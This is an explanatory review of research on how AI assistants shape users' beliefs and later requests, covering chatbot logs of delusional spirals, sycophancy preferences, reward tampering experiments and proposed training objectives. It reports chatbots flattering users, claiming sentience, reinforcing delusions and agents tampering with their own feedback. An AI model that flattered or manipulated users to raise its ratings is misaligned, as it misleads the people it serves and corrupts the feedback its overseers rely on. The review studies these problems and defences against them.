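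This pattern resembles the result of the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which ratings fell once buyers learned what they had bought. However, the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed.

The study therefore has evidence that users changed and that approval was higher, but the link between the two is only a correlation. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different response. People who want reassurance about a personal problem may give a thumbs-up more readily whatever the response, though the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area.

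They also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, sampled up to 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the one that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Picking from more responses barely changed how often the chosen one was disempowering. So users can prefer disempowering responses without training necessarily rewarding them. But this reward model didn't discourage such responses either, and one trained only on thumbs-ups might favour them.

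### Logs of delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who became absorbed in delusions while talking to a chatbot. Many of them came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already appeared in the news. Their delusions included believing they had invented faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious AI.

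The researchers defined 28 features of a message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each definition fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 judgments, the model's results matched the majority judgment of human raters 78% of the time. Using this method, they found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims of sentience in 21.2% of chatbots' messages.

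They also tested which features went with longer conversations. Their regression has roughly this form:

log(messages remaining) = a + b·(feature present) + c·(position in the conversation)

If b is 0.69, a message with the feature is followed by about twice as many messages as one without it, because e^0.69 is about 2. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after a chatbot overstated its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

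The regression can't show whether these romantic messages kept people talking. It adjusts for a message's position, meaning how far through its conversation the message comes. At the halfway point, a conversation of 100 messages has 50 left and a conversation of 40 has 20 left, so after this adjustment the regression is mostly comparing long conversations with short ones. Romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people may have been more likely to turn to romance in a long one. Moore and colleagues accept that the influence could run either way.

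The logs also don't show how common such spirals are. The researchers collected them because something had gone wrong, and left out logs with no sign of delusion. The same 19 logs could have turned up whether one in a thousand heavy users had a spiral or one in a million. The chatbots flattered these users in more than 70% of their messages, but this doesn't show that flattery caused the delusions, because chatbots might flatter people who stay well just as often. To estimate the risk, researchers would need logs from similar users who came to no harm.

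The researchers also had no ratings of the responses. A label like Chai's, which rewards a response if the user keeps writing, would count longer conversations as approval, but an ordinary rating would not. Deeply affected users kept coming back, but the logs don't show whether the responses changed them or would have scored well.

### A model of mutual influence

One explanation for the spirals is a loop, in which the user suggests a false idea, the chatbot endorses it and the user becomes more convinced. Another is that the chatbot merely echoes a delusion that would have developed anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (April 2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues compared these explanations using logs from 19 people, apparently the same ones. They labeled each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion.

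Their model predicts the log-odds that a user's next message will endorse one. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

α is the user's baseline. z₁ is the influence built up by the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, z₂ is the same for the user's own, and β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each one counts. Each influence changes by the rule

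z_new = e^(−λ) · (z_old + u)

Here u is the number of new delusional messages since the last turn, and λ sets how quickly influence fades. Half the influence disappears after ln 2/λ turns, the half-life. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

The table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another over the next three turns of whoever it influences, worked out from the average estimates:

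| Influence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| User on their own messages | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own messages | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 | 2.52 |

For a typical user with no other recent delusional messages, a delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%. A delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from about 7% to 21%. The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot, but both are mostly gone within three turns. Delusions persist mainly because each side, especially the chatbot, stays consistent with its own earlier messages. Averaged over all messages, the chatbot's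 influence on itself is almost three times as large as its influence on the user.

Including the chatbot's influence on the user improved the model's predictions far more than chance would explain. This supports the loop, but it is only evidence that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's. If a user brings up a conspiracy and both sides stay on the subject, each side's messages will predict the other's even if neither changes the other's mind. The labels may also exaggerate the link. The classifier read the three previous messages before judging each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

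The model also assumes that influence fades at a steady rate and resets to zero in every new conversation. It therefore can't detect beliefs that users carry from one conversation to the next, which is the influence that would matter most for later requests. Because the logs contain no ratings, the model provides some evidence of an effect on users but can't show whether that effect increases their approval.

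### Users who prefer something else

Many people prefer an assistant that doesn't flatter them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance, but 45.4% chose one of the others. Those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

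A single assistant trained on everyone's approval would probably still move toward flattery, because most users prefer it. Williams and colleagues trained models that learned to flatter only the simulated users who liked it. An assistant that remembers its users could learn to do the same, and the people most willing to object to flattery would then see the least of it.

Users sometimes correct an assistant. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that people resisted its instructions more often than its verdicts on who was right or wrong. Pushback was still much less common than acceptance.

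It is less clear whether people get tired of flattery and leave. In the three-week trial, participants felt more understood by the flattering assistant over time, and they were about as likely to finish as those using the other assistants. But they earned a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions, so some may have stayed for the money.

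## Which influence on the next request is acceptable?

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. If the nudge gets her energized, she rates being nudged at +100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want it. Carroll and colleagues gave this example the same scores and the same rules for how the person changes as the one about Bob, whom an AI system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Yet most people would probably want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

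A good tutor changes what a student asks next. A doctor who explains a diagnosis has the same effect on a patient, as does an assistant that asks a user a clarifying question. An assistant that never influenced the next request would be useless, so anyone who wants to prevent steering has to decide which kinds of influence are unacceptable.

### Normative ambiguity

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best by the standards of every state the person could reach. Bob and Diana are both in such situations, because his view of the conspiracy theories changes once he is converted, and her view of the nudges depends on whether she is tired or energetic.

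A training objective that uses only the scores and the rules for how people change must treat Bob and Diana alike. An assistant that might be talking to either of them will therefore treat at least one of them wrongly.

This description may leave out details that matter. Perhaps the system lied to Bob, while Diana signed up for a trainer because she wanted to be pushed. Carroll and colleagues accept that such details could separate the two cases, but they doubt that developers could write down everything relevant or get it from people's ratings. Their model also can't directly express a preference about being influenced, which is what Diana would reveal by signing up. Even consent doesn't always settle whether influence is acceptable. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget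 that and order fast food.

Many everyday cases are easier because they depend on facts. The user's state of mind doesn't affect whether the café's cash forecast leaves out three months of rent, so a developer can reject the flattering response without choosing between versions of the user. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in someone's beliefs generally shouldn't count as a change in what they want, although methods that learn from people's ratings mix the two. When developers can check the facts, they can use them to score responses, as hindsight feedback did with the television's resolution.

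The hard cases are those in which a person's goals change without anyone misleading them. Suppose the café user asks for a letter to the bank. The assistant asks whether they have thought of starting with a market stall, and they spend the evening asking about stalls. Afterwards they are glad the assistant raised the idea, but that morning they would have called the question a distraction.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

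Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person evaluates the assistant's actions:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Satisfaction as the person changes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Approval in retrospect | Ignores any objections the person had earlier |
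| Initial reward | The person at the start | What they first wanted | Can lock them in or make them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | What that person would want | Can't aim for anything better than the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no change to how they develop | Satisfaction without influence | Often permits only inaction |
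| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Immediate satisfaction | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | What that version wants | Somebody has to choose the right version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Improvements that no version objects to | Often permits only inaction |

Judging responses by the user's initial standards seems safe, because an assistant can't raise its score by changing those standards. In the café example, the flattering response would get 0.78, the score the user would have given it before reading it, rather than the 0.82 they give it afterwards. A developer could train this way by training a reward model on the user's early ratings, freezing it, and using it to score every response in long simulated conversations.

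But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward model every few months might not help, because the chatbot may have kept Charlie from changing, and he would then give it the same ratings again.

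This objective can also reward changing someone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores itself by this ambition should persuade him to become a poet and to remain one. He then hates being a poet, but the objective doesn't count his later misery.

The natural shifts objective allows for changes the person would have gone through anyway. It scores each action by the standards they might have had at that time without the assistant, weighted by how likely each set of standards was. In a hypothetical example, 30% of users like the café owner would have come to value blunt advice within a month. They would give the honest response 0.90 and the flattering one 0.50, while the rest would still give 0.80 and 0.78. The honest response then scores 0.83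 and the flattering one about 0.70.

To train an assistant this way, a company would need to know how people develop without it. It could follow people who haven't started using the assistant, but they may differ from those who have, and nobody can observe how someone who has used it daily for two years would have developed otherwise. The natural course may also be bad. If Bob's friends were about to convert him to conspiracy theories anyway, this objective would reward the system for showing them to him. The objective also gives a tutor no credit for leaving a student with better judgment than they would have developed alone.

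ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence only if every version of the person accepts it. The UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A way of behaving, π, passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the total score that the person would expect to give in state θ. Among the options that pass, the assistant picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

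This rule would allow plenty of ordinary help. A user who wants a program that splits a text file is likely to welcome a question about punctuation both before and after answering it. A student who wants to learn algebra will probably approve of the tutor at every stage. But the rule blocks an action if any version of the user objects, so it allows no action for Bob or Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

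A developer would need to know which states a user could reach and how the user would score the assistant in each. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn this from a large and varied group of people, assuming that different people pass through the same states. In a cruder version for an assistant, the developer might collect ratings of a piece of advice from people who haven't followed it and from people who have followed it for a month. The developer would then reward the advice only if both groups prefer it to no advice.

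Doing "nothing" is also hard to define for an assistant. It could mean that the assistant refuses, that it gives a plain answer with no offer at the end, or that the user goes to a search engine instead. An offer to write a cover letter is an extra influence compared with a plain answer, but even the plain answer is an influence compared with having no assistant.

### Removing the reward for changing people

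Krueger and colleagues avoid having to choose between the person before and after their preferences change. They want designers to remove the reward for changing people's preferences without adding one for keeping them the same, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

The distinction matters because a penalty on all influence can favor flattery over honesty. In the café example, suppose the user already believes the plan is ready, and the developer subtracts 0.05 from the score of any response that changes this belief. The honest response falls from 0.80 to 0.75 and loses to the flattering one at 0.78, which is not penalized because it leaves the user's mistaken belief unchanged.

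Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the reward with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, takes a more general approach. It first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. It then trains the system on the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

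In the simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

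For an assistant, the delicate part would be the user's beliefs and wishes, including what they ask next. The score for a response a is

U(a, Z_default)

where U is the total reward and Z_default is how the user would have developed after some default response. In the café example, the ordinary session totals were 1.40 for the honest response and 1.68 for the flattering one. Suppose that the default response would have led the user to ask for a rebuilt forecast, which is worth 0.60. Both responses now get 0.60 for the second request, so the totals are 1.40 and 1.38, and honesty wins. If the default would have led to the cover letter, both get 0.90 and honesty still wins by 0.02. The assistant can still write the cover letter well if the user asks for it, but it gets no credit for having prompted the request.

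A developer could treat the current rating in the same way, by estimating how the user would have scored the response if it hadn't affected them. That would address flattery that raises its own score from 0.78 to 0.82, a case MONA doesn't cover.

Z_default is hard to estimate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating the user under a trusted default policy, using a rule for how people's views tend to drift, or recording the user's state at the start and holding it fixed. They point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects over more than one step, so a developer also needs a simulator or further assumptions. In their recommender simulation, all three methods worked about equally well and added less than 15% to training time. However, they had access to the simulator that generated the users, and no company has such a simulator for its real users.

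They changed only the score that decided which recommenders to copy. A company could in principle change the score it uses to choose between versions of an assistant, without altering the training updates.

Removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, so that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulated users weren't stable, since even random recommendations shifted their tastes. They also describe a user who is most interested in the content that would radicalise them. A system that only tries to interest this user will do harm even if it isn't rewarded for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that people's political preferences may be fairly stable because those preferences already withstand competing pressures. Such stability seems more plausible for most voters than for someone beginning to suffer from delusions.

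### Asking about a response the user didn't get

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed a simpler way to stop an action from influencing its own rating in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person to score the other, and training uses only that score. In a simulated 3D world where agents could tamper with their feedback, standard agents did, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did their task well.

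Suppose reading the flattering response puts the café user in a good mood, which adds 0.04 to any rating they give next. Under ordinary training, this raises flattery's score from 0.78 to 0.82, above honesty's 0.80. Suppose instead that the user reads one response and rates a second, independently drawn one. If the model produces each kind half the time, the good mood adds an average of 0.02 to both scores, so honesty again scores higher, at 0.82 to flattery's 0.80.

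The proof holds only if the influence adds the same amount to the score of every action the person might rate. If flattery makes users fonder of flattery in particular, decoupling won't cancel the effect. Conversation adds another problem because a user has to read a response to rate it, and reading it may influence them too, whereas a supervisor can judge a robot's proposed action before the robot acts.

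### Comparing a chatbot with a citizens' assembly

Hewitt and colleagues judge influence by the process that produced it, so that people don't have to agree on which opinions are right. Their DeliberationBench, published in March 2026, uses deliberative polls as the standard, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly.

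The benchmark covers 65 policy proposals from four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. The proposals range from tax and voting reform to how chatbots should behave. For the new experiment, Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each person a topic and a model. Those in the policy group sent the model two to ten messages over about ten minutes on average. The researchers then compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

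The match in direction between the conversations and the polls was statistically significant for questions on both US politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants liked some much more than others. For example, they rated DeepSeek V3.1 highly and GPT-5 below most of the others.

Unlike the conversations, the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, by 0.31 points on average. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which opponents in a discussion group wouldn't do, but they didn't test this.

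Different changes in individuals can also produce the same average. If a chatbot moves one person up by 3 points and another down by 2, the average rises by half a point, just as it would in a poll where both people rose by half a point. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a chatbot could move opinions in the same direction as a poll by quite different means.

They raise several objections to the standard. Experts have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The idea of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were in the US. Polls also go out of date, which is why the benchmark leaves out immigration. Finally, a chatbot might give someone better information than the poll did, and it would then be wrong to mark the model down for leading them to a different view.

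For these reasons, Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a training target. Developers who rewarded a model for moving people toward the poll results would be rewarding particular opinions, as under the privileged objective in the table above. The benchmark is more useful for detecting problems, especially if a model moves opinions away from the polls in a direction that benefits its maker. It is of little use for personal requests, such as Diana's about working out, because there are no deliberative polls on them.

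### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

In their published principles, the companies oppose some kinds of influence but don't choose a version of the user. Anthropic explains in *Claude is a space to think* (February 2026) that advertising would give it an incentive to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return. It adds that "the most useful AI interaction might be a short one". Reliance on Claude would raise both measures, which is a reason not to use retention to choose between versions of the user. But a low return rate isn't a sign of success either, since a student may come back every day because they are learning a lot.

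OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, rules out using them for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should help people make their own best decisions, including by giving critical feedback. That would favour the honest response about the café. The word "agenda" fits a sponsored answer better than it fits flattery, because a model that flatters people because flattery scored well in training can steer them without having an agenda.

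OpenAI says it trains its models to follow its Model Spec and that the models in its products don't yet fully do so. Raters or a reward model can check a single response for pressure or missing criticism. Training on whether a user has gradually stopped making decisions alone would require records of the same user over time, because one response doesn't show that change.

Under the spec, the assistant should follow the later of two conflicting instructions from the same user. On a plain reading, Alice gets her fast food if both of her requests are in the same conversation. The rule protects her from being stuck with a decision she has abandoned, but it also stops her from using the assistant to hold herself to a diet. A company could get around this by building a diet app on OpenAI's models that refuses to order fast food. Instructions from the app's developer outrank those from its users,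 so if Alice chose that app, her later requests wouldn't override the refusal.
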